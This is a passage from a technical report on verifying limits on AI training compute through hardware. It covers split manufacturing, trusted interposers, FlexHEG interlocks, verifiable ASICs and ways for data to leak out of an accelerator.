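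Because the analysis destroys the chip, a designer can respond to a reported bypass by claiming that the laboratory made it up or cut open a different chip. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* suggests doing the analysis in public, or stopping partway and keeping the remains as proof. A half-dissolved chip can no longer prove its identity by signing with its secret key, so the notes also suggest a physical watermark. A simpler step would be to have the chip sign a fresh random number in front of both sides, then keep the chip in view until the inspectors open it. The verifier and the designer could also seal a second chip made from the same masks for a later test, although that would help only if the bypass was in every chip.

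The verifier also needs to test its inspectors, because a lazy or bribed laboratory could pass every chip. It can use the Bochum red team's trick of secretly changing a few cells in the layout file that it gives the laboratory, then seeing whether the laboratory reports them. This costs almost nothing and gives an estimate of q for each kind of change. If a laboratory finds 16 of 20 planted changes, q is about 0.8 for changes of that kind. The trick is better suited to this than mixing in deliberately modified chips, which the workshop considered, because those would require the manufacturer's help and so could create new opportunities for an attack.

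The notes also propose letting whistleblowers name chips for inspection if they put down a deposit, which would discourage frivolous claims. A tip could be far more effective than a larger sample. If only 100 of the 100,000 chips contain a bypass, a random sample of 300 will probably miss all of them, but an engineer who knows which racks they are in could lead inspectors to one.

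## Split manufacturing and separately built checking hardware

In the methods covered so far, the designer builds everything and the verifier only checks the result. The verifier could instead have someone else build the parts it relies on. Split manufacturing is the best-known way to divide a chip between companies, but researchers invented it to protect designers from foundries. Unlike split manufacturing, giving the verifier its own checking hardware takes some control away from the designer.

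### How split manufacturing works

A foundry makes a chip's transistors first, then adds layers of metal wiring on top. In split manufacturing, one foundry makes the transistors and the lowest wiring, and another adds the rest. This lets a customer use an advanced foundry without showing it the whole design. Perez and Pagliarini (2020), in *A Survey on Split Manufacturing*, trace the idea to a white paper that two American universities sent to the Pentagon's research agency in about 2006. According to Semiconductor Digest's *Insights From Leading Edge* (2013), IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, announced in 2011 a programme to develop it. IARPA wanted American researchers and companies to have access to the fastest commercial chips, with assurance that foundries had made them as designed and had not copied them.

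The process has four steps:

1. The designer draws a complete layout that follows the manufacturing rules of both foundries.
2. Software cuts the layout at a chosen metal layer and saves the two parts as separate files.
3. The advanced foundry, which the designer doesn't trust, makes the transistors and the wiring below the cut.
4. A trusted foundry receives the unfinished wafers, lines up its masks with the existing pattern and adds the upper wiring. It can use older equipment because upper wires are usually wider.

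The advanced foundry sees every transistor but not the wires above the cut. A cut just above the lowest metal layer hides nearly all the connections between gates, while a cut higher up hides only the longer ones.

A low cut is harder to manufacture, because the trusted foundry's vias have to land on wires that the other foundry made. The widths must satisfy

wire width ≥ via width + 2 × margin

where the margin is the metal that must surround the via on each side. If the trusted foundry's vias are 100 nm wide and need a 20 nm margin, the advanced foundry has to make its top wires at least 140 nm wide. That can waste much of the space that the advanced process was supposed to save.

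Researchers have built working prototypes of split-manufactured chips. One team had GlobalFoundries in Singapore make the transistors of several 130 nm test chips and IBM in Vermont add the wiring. Ten samples of a small memory chip ran at the same clock speed as a version made entirely in Singapore. Another team made a programmable chip at 65 nm. Perez and Pagliarini report almost no manufacturing faults in such prototypes and a performance loss of about 5%. An abstract on SemiWiki describes the loss for 130 nm test chips as "negligible". These were small chips made with old processes, so they are weak evidence of how many faults or how much performance loss splitting would cause in a leading accelerator.

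The commercial obstacles may be greater than the technical ones. In NDIA's *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), a working group from the US defence industry saw no near-term prospect of using an untrusted foundry for the transistors. Each pairing of foundries is effectively a new manufacturing process, which somebody has to pay to develop and test. The foundries would also have to share some of their most closely guarded information.

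### Guessing the hidden wires

An advanced foundry that wants to copy the design, or find a good place for a hardware Trojan, can try to work out the missing wires. Layout software puts connected gates close together to save space and reduce signal delay, so a wire that ends at the cut probably continues to a loose end nearby. The foundry can also rule out connections that would make the circuit too slow or overload a gate. An attacker who has a finished chip can also use a SAT solver to search for wiring that reproduces the chip's behaviour.

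| Method | Circuit size in gates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest loose end | 3,513 | 94% of hidden connections correct |
| Distance, timing and load | 94,249 | 17% correct |
| Nearest loose end, larger circuit | 847,000 | About 5% correct |
| SAT solver with a finished chip | 94,249 | A circuit with the same behaviour |

Guessing from distance alone works much better on small circuits than on large ones. Designers can also mislead the attacker, for instance by connecting gates wrongly in the lower half and correcting them in the upper half. On the 3,513-gate circuit, this reduced the share of correct guesses from 94% to zero, with an overhead of less than 10%. Perez and Pagliarini conclude that the security of split manufacturing is still disputed, partly because research teams test it on different circuits and measure success differently.

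### Why splitting doesn't stop a dishonest designer

Both sides of that dispute assume that the designer is honest and has something to hide from the foundry. Perez and Pagliarini write that an attacker who already has the netlist "completely nullifies" the protection. A dishonest designer wrote the netlist and supplies both halves of the layout. If the designer includes an unmetered matrix unit, one foundry will make the unit's transistors and the other will add its wires, without either doing anything wrong. The verifier gains only a second company whose records it can compare with the approved layout.

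A narrow exception applies if the verifier makes or inspects one of the halves. If the cut is just above the lowest metal layer and the verifier runs the plant that adds the wiring, it can make sure that nearly every connection between gates matches the approved netlist. A spare matrix unit would be useless without wires, and nobody could secretly disconnect the meter. The verifier could also image the transistors on some wafers before the wiring is added, without having to strip away the upper metal layers.

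Splitting the chip at a low metal layer would require the verifier's plant to make wires almost as fine as the advanced foundry's, and very few countries have such a plant. An older plant could add the wiring above a higher split, but a complete matrix unit, with its own wiring, might then fit below the split. Even full control of the wiring only guarantees that the chip matches the netlist, so it doesn't protect against a bypass that the auditors missed in the netlist.

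### A verifier's die in the same package

Dividing a product between separate pieces of silicon, called dies, is easier than dividing it between the layers of one die. Many accelerators already combine several dies in a package. NDIA's working group expected this approach to be useful for many military chips, with a trusted foundry making only the sensitive die. The drawbacks are extra development, some loss of performance and new connections that an attacker could tap. *TetrisLock* (2025), a paper on quantum circuits, notes that stacked chips can often be divided into a "control" layer, which doesn't need an advanced process, and a "computation" layer, which does. *A Modern Approach to IP Protection and Trojan Prevention* (Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues, 2020) extends split manufacturing to stacked chips.

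For a treaty, the verifier could supply a die containing the meter and the root of trust, but the die's placement matters a lot. Knechtel and colleagues note that a root of trust on its own die can monitor only part of the rest of the system, so a malicious die or hidden logic in the network connecting the dies can bypass it. A meter placed beside the accelerator would have the same problem, because it would count only the work reported to it.

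*2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) recommends putting the trusted logic in the interposer, a slab of silicon that sits under the dies in many packages and contains the wires that connect them. Most interposers contain only wires, but an "active" one can also contain logic. If a trusted plant makes the interposer, all traffic between the dies has to pass through trusted circuits. The interposer can use older, larger transistors, for example from a 65 nm process, which makes it easier to find a suitable plant.

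Monitors in the interposer check each memory read or write request against a list of the addresses each die may use, and block any request the list doesn't allow. The interposer itself labels each request with its sender, so a die can't pretend to be another one. Other checkers examine the messages that keep the dies' copies of shared data consistent, because malicious messages could otherwise get around the address rules.

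On a 64-core processor design, checking these messages reduced performance by about 4% on average. The version with the active interposer still used 3.2% less power overall than an unprotected version with a plain interposer, and 18.5% less silicon, because the network and voltage regulators moved off the other dies. The slowdown is greater for programs that communicate more, so the 4% figure may not apply to an AI accelerator such as the H100, which exchanges about three terabytes per second with its memory.

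The interposer monitors only traffic, so it still misses arithmetic done inside a die. A die can load two matrices once and multiply them many times without sending anything. Knechtel and colleagues also say that researchers haven't yet addressed the weaknesses of AI systems built from several companies' dies.

A verifier could partly close this gap with the voltage regulators, although Williams and colleagues don't propose them for this purpose. If all the accelerator's power came through the verifier's interposer, the verifier could measure how much energy the chip used. A chip that needs at least 0.7 picojoules per operation (700 watts at 10^15 operations per second) can do at most 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule, so the measured energy would limit hidden work even in a matrix unit with no connection to the meter. The verifier would have to measure the chip's best possible efficiency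 itself, since a designer could understate it.

### The FlexHEG proposals

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would use a separate security processor to control what enters and leaves the accelerator. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by the British government research funder ARIA, introduces the idea. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two main components: a guarantee processor that would check compliance with the rules and sign the results, and a secure enclosure that would show signs of tampering or disable the accelerator when someone tampers with it.

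Unlike an accelerator, the guarantee processor can be small, open-source and made by a company that the verifier chooses. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing scans of randomly selected processors with the published design. The verifier could also buy three processors from different manufacturers, run the same program on each and accept the majority result. Inspecting a small processor is affordable. NDIA's working group estimated in 2017 that taking apart and imaging a 14 nm die measuring 5 mm on each side cost about $200,000.

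In the strongest version, the guarantee processor controls an "interlock", the only path by which data and instructions can reach the accelerator. The interlock could be a block on the accelerator's die, a separate die beside it, part of the memory or a device on the network. It would encrypt everything that leaves the enclosure so that only approved accelerators could read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate the computing overhead by assuming that encryption takes 75 simple operations per byte and comparing that with an H100's 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second.

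| H100 connection | Traffic per second | Encryption work as a share of the chip's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 3,000 GB | 11% |
| Links to nearby GPUs (NVLink) | 900 GB | 3% |
| Connection to the server and wider network (PCIe) | 128 GB | 0.5% |

These are rough calculations, not measurements, and a dedicated encryption circuit might be more efficient. The network card is the easiest place to put an interlock in existing data centres, because operators can replace it without changing the accelerator.

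However, a network card can't monitor the traffic between GPUs in the same rack. Nvidia's NVL72 rack connects 72 GPUs by NVLink. If each GPU performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, as assumed earlier, the rack could perform 2.5 × 10^23 operations in 100 days without sending traffic through a network card. That is 0.25% of a 10^26-operation limit, so interlocks on the network cards could still prevent a very large hidden run, provided that racks had no other way to exchange data.

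The guarantee processor would also check the accelerator's work by repeating a random part of it. Petrie and Aarne suggest making the processor powerful enough to match one of the 192 main computing blocks on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. If it repeated one result in 192, it would have a 41% chance of catching at least one false result if there were 100, and a 99.5% chance if there were 1,000.

To count the operations behind a whole training run, each interlock would keep a list of the accelerators that could have influenced its data, with the highest count it has received for each. It would attach the list to everything it sends. Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the interlocks kept only running totals, A's interlock would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting A's operations twice.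 With separate entries for A and B, it would get the correct total of 3,000. A list covering a million accelerators would take up about 30 megabytes.

An operator might try to reset the count by exporting a half-trained model and importing it again as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne would require an auditor to confirm where incoming data came from, or impose a delay of perhaps three months. With a three-month delay and a limit of 10^26 operations per run, reaching 10^27 would take at least 30 months.

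This method adds up counts correctly, but it works only if each interlock has an accurate count of its own accelerator's operations. Petrie and Aarne suggest obtaining that count from the accelerator's performance counters, its program code or its power use. If the designer's counter leaves out a matrix unit, every total based on it will be too low. Repeating some of the work doesn't solve this, because it shows only that the accelerator did the declared work correctly and can't rule out undeclared work. Reading the accelerator's memory might reveal undeclared work, but the request may pass through the designer's circuits, which could return false data.

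Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in FlexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace others in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. Adding separate devices to existing accelerators would be faster. They think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today. For verification, though, an enclosure only has to make tampering with many chips noticeable.

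### Joint design and supervised manufacture

The verifier could also help make the accelerator, as Harack and colleagues propose for rival states. In joint design, engineers from both sides would write or approve the RTL and run their own copies of the design software. The verifier's engineers should write the meter and the logic that connects it to the matrix units, because reviewers are more likely to overlook a problem in someone else's code. This arrangement would require the designer to reveal the most secrets, and the people who learn them might work for a competitor. There are no published measurements of its cost. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding new features to all the leading accelerators would take one to four years, even with the manufacturers' help.

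Supervised manufacture would then make sure that the foundry builds the approved design. The NDIA paper describes the steps that inspectors would have to watch. The foundry adjusts the shapes in the layout file so that they print correctly and adds filler metal to keep each layer flat. A mask shop then converts the file for its own machines. A hash of the approved layout therefore won't match the data used to make the masks, so inspectors would have to check each change to the file.

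Inspectors would also have to stay, because masks wear out and someone could alter the design when the foundry orders replacements. They could keep the approved masks under seal and record which wafers each set was used for, since a trusted mask shop is of little use if the foundry can switch to another set. When the chips are finished, each side could publish its own list of the chips' public keys. Petrie and Aarne suggest something similar so that outsiders can check that the lists agree.

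Since 2004, a Pentagon programme has accredited "trusted foundries" to make military chips under secrecy or export controls. By 2017 the programme's most advanced process was 32 nm, available from only one company, while commercial foundries already offered 14 and 16 nm. The best process at any other accredited foundry was 90 nm, which Intel and others had introduced more than ten years earlier.

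This seems to be mainly because the military buys too few chips to influence the leading foundries. A treaty covering most of the world's AI accelerators would have much more leverage. Even so, a foundry whose advanced plants cost billions of dollars would accept supervision only if it slowed production very little. Supervision also can't find a bypass in the approved design, so it is much more useful together with joint design than alone.

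### Vintage processors

Another way to get a trustworthy checker is to use one built before anyone had a reason to sabotage it. The physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser tried this for nuclear disarmament inspections. Inspectors may need to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning its secret design, so a computer analyses the radiation measurements and shows only whether the object passes. The country that owns the warhead fears that the computer will leak secrets, and the inspectors fear that it will pass a fake.

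Kütt and Glaser built a prototype for warhead inspections around the 6502, a processor from 1975. Nobody making such a chip in the 1970s could have planned to cheat in an inspection decades later. The 6502 has only a few thousand transistors, which are large enough to see under an ordinary microscope.

An old processor is far too slow to check an accelerator's arithmetic. The 6502 runs at about a million cycles per second and has no multiplication instruction. If it needs 100 cycles to multiply two small numbers, it can do 10,000 multiplications per second, and would need roughly 3,000 years to repeat one second of work by an accelerator that performs 10^15 operations per second. Checking a warhead is much easier for such a processor because it only has to process a small set of measurements and give a yes-or-no result.

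A data centre could still use an old processor for slow but important jobs, such as comparing the reported total with the limit or choosing which chips to inspect. The verifier would have to open a sample of these processors to make sure they weren't modern chips in old packages. The old processor would also depend on whatever connects it to the accelerator, so a false total from the meter would still look correct.

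### Verifiable ASICs

A slow chip can check a much faster one if the fast chip has to prove that its answers are correct. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) presents a design for such a pair of chips, called Zebra. (An ASIC is a chip made for one job.) An untrusted foundry with an advanced process would make the fast chip, the prover, and a trusted foundry with an older process would make the checker. The checker could also be a processor old enough to predate concerns about hardware Trojans.

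The computation has to consist of layers of additions and multiplications, and the two chips then follow a protocol:

1. The checker sends the input to the prover, which computes the output and returns it.
2. The checker uses random numbers to combine all the claimed outputs into one value.
3. The prover answers a series of random questions that link this value to a single value for the layer before.
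4. They repeat this for each layer until they reach the input, which the checker knows and can test directly.

A prover that gives a wrong output has to keep lying consistently without knowing the next question. Suppose there are d layers of G gates each, |y| output numbers, and the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime p. The chance that a false output passes is less than

(log₂|y| + 5·d·log₂G) / p

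with each logarithm rounded up. For 20 layers of 16,384 gates, 16,384 outputs and p = 2^61 − 1, this is about 6 × 10^-16. The limit holds however powerful the prover is.

The checker saves less work than this might suggest. If half of the gates multiply, the computation takes about 164,000 multiplications, and by Wahby and colleagues' cost formula, the checker still does about 100,000. Zebra is worthwhile only if the computation has tens of thousands of operations and the prover's manufacturing process is more than a decade ahead of the checker's.

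Wahby and colleagues compared Zebra, using a 7 nm prover and a 350 nm checker, with a single trusted 350 nm chip that does all the work itself. They used simulations and a cost model, and did not manufacture the chips. Zebra did two to three times better on large versions of a transform used in signal processing, and about twice as well on several hundred simultaneous elliptic-curve calculations. It still needed orders of magnitude more resources than running the same computation on an advanced chip without any proof. Zebra also needs fresh secret data prepared in advance, and in one example a 10-terabyte drive of this data would last about a day. *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017) includes that preparation in the overhead of such systems, along with the prover's and checker's work.

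For AI, the results are mixed. Most of the work is matrix multiplication, which is easy to check even without Zebra, using a method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s. If the accelerator claims that A × B = C, the checker picks a random list of numbers r and tests whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns takes 2 × 10^12 operations, but this test takes 6 × 10^8, about 3,300 times fewer. The checker has to choose r after it receives C. It also has to read all three matrices, so it needs a fast connection even though it does little arithmetic.

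Cryptographic proofs of a whole neural network take much more computation. They have to cover steps such as comparisons, and they use arithmetic on remainders, which handles the rounded numbers in AI chips poorly. The zkLLM system, published in 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters, which a GPU can run in about a second. With the same thousandfold slowdown, a 100-day training run would take 270 years, or 2.7 years if proofs were 100 times faster. Proving one randomly chosen step in 1,000 would be more realistic, if the operator had already committed to the results of every step.

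A proof also has the same limitation as FlexHEG's repeated calculations. It shows that an answer is correct, but a dishonest designer's accelerator can solve the declared problems correctly while working on something else.

### Closing the other routes into the accelerator

Hidden work is useful to the operator only if the data can get in and the results can get out. Wahby and colleagues therefore require that the prover connect only to the checker. They also require that the prover have no other way to affect the checker, which may call for separate power supplies and electromagnetic shielding. A verifier's interposer, an interlock or an old processor needs the same isolation.

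An accelerator could communicate with the outside by many routes, including the main network, its memory, the links to nearby chips, the test pins and the controller that manages the server. Inspectors would have to trace every connection on the package and show that it either ends at the trusted part or can't carry useful data. This is probably easier than inspecting the accelerator's logic, because connections between dies are usually tens of micrometres apart, far enough for X-ray equipment to show them. They would also have to check for radio transmitters, and for data stored in the chip before it was installed.

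Very slow leaks matter less for large training runs. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, is 200 gigabytes and would take more than six years to leak at 1,000 bytes per second. But a stolen key or a short answer from a hidden model could leak in a second, so an agreement that restricts what AI systems are used for would need much stricter isolation than one that limits training.

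The approved route for data to leave the accelerator is the hardest to close, because the accelerator has to return results and could hide other data inside them. Rounding makes this easier, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and a checker that allows for this will also accept small deliberate changes. If the accelerator could set the last bit of every 16-bit number it sent over a 900-gigabyte-per-second link, it could leak 56 gigabytes per second, enough to send out the 200-gigabyte model in less than four seconds. The verifier could require a fixed order for every addition, so that any correct chip produces exactly the same bits, though this would slow the computation somewhat.
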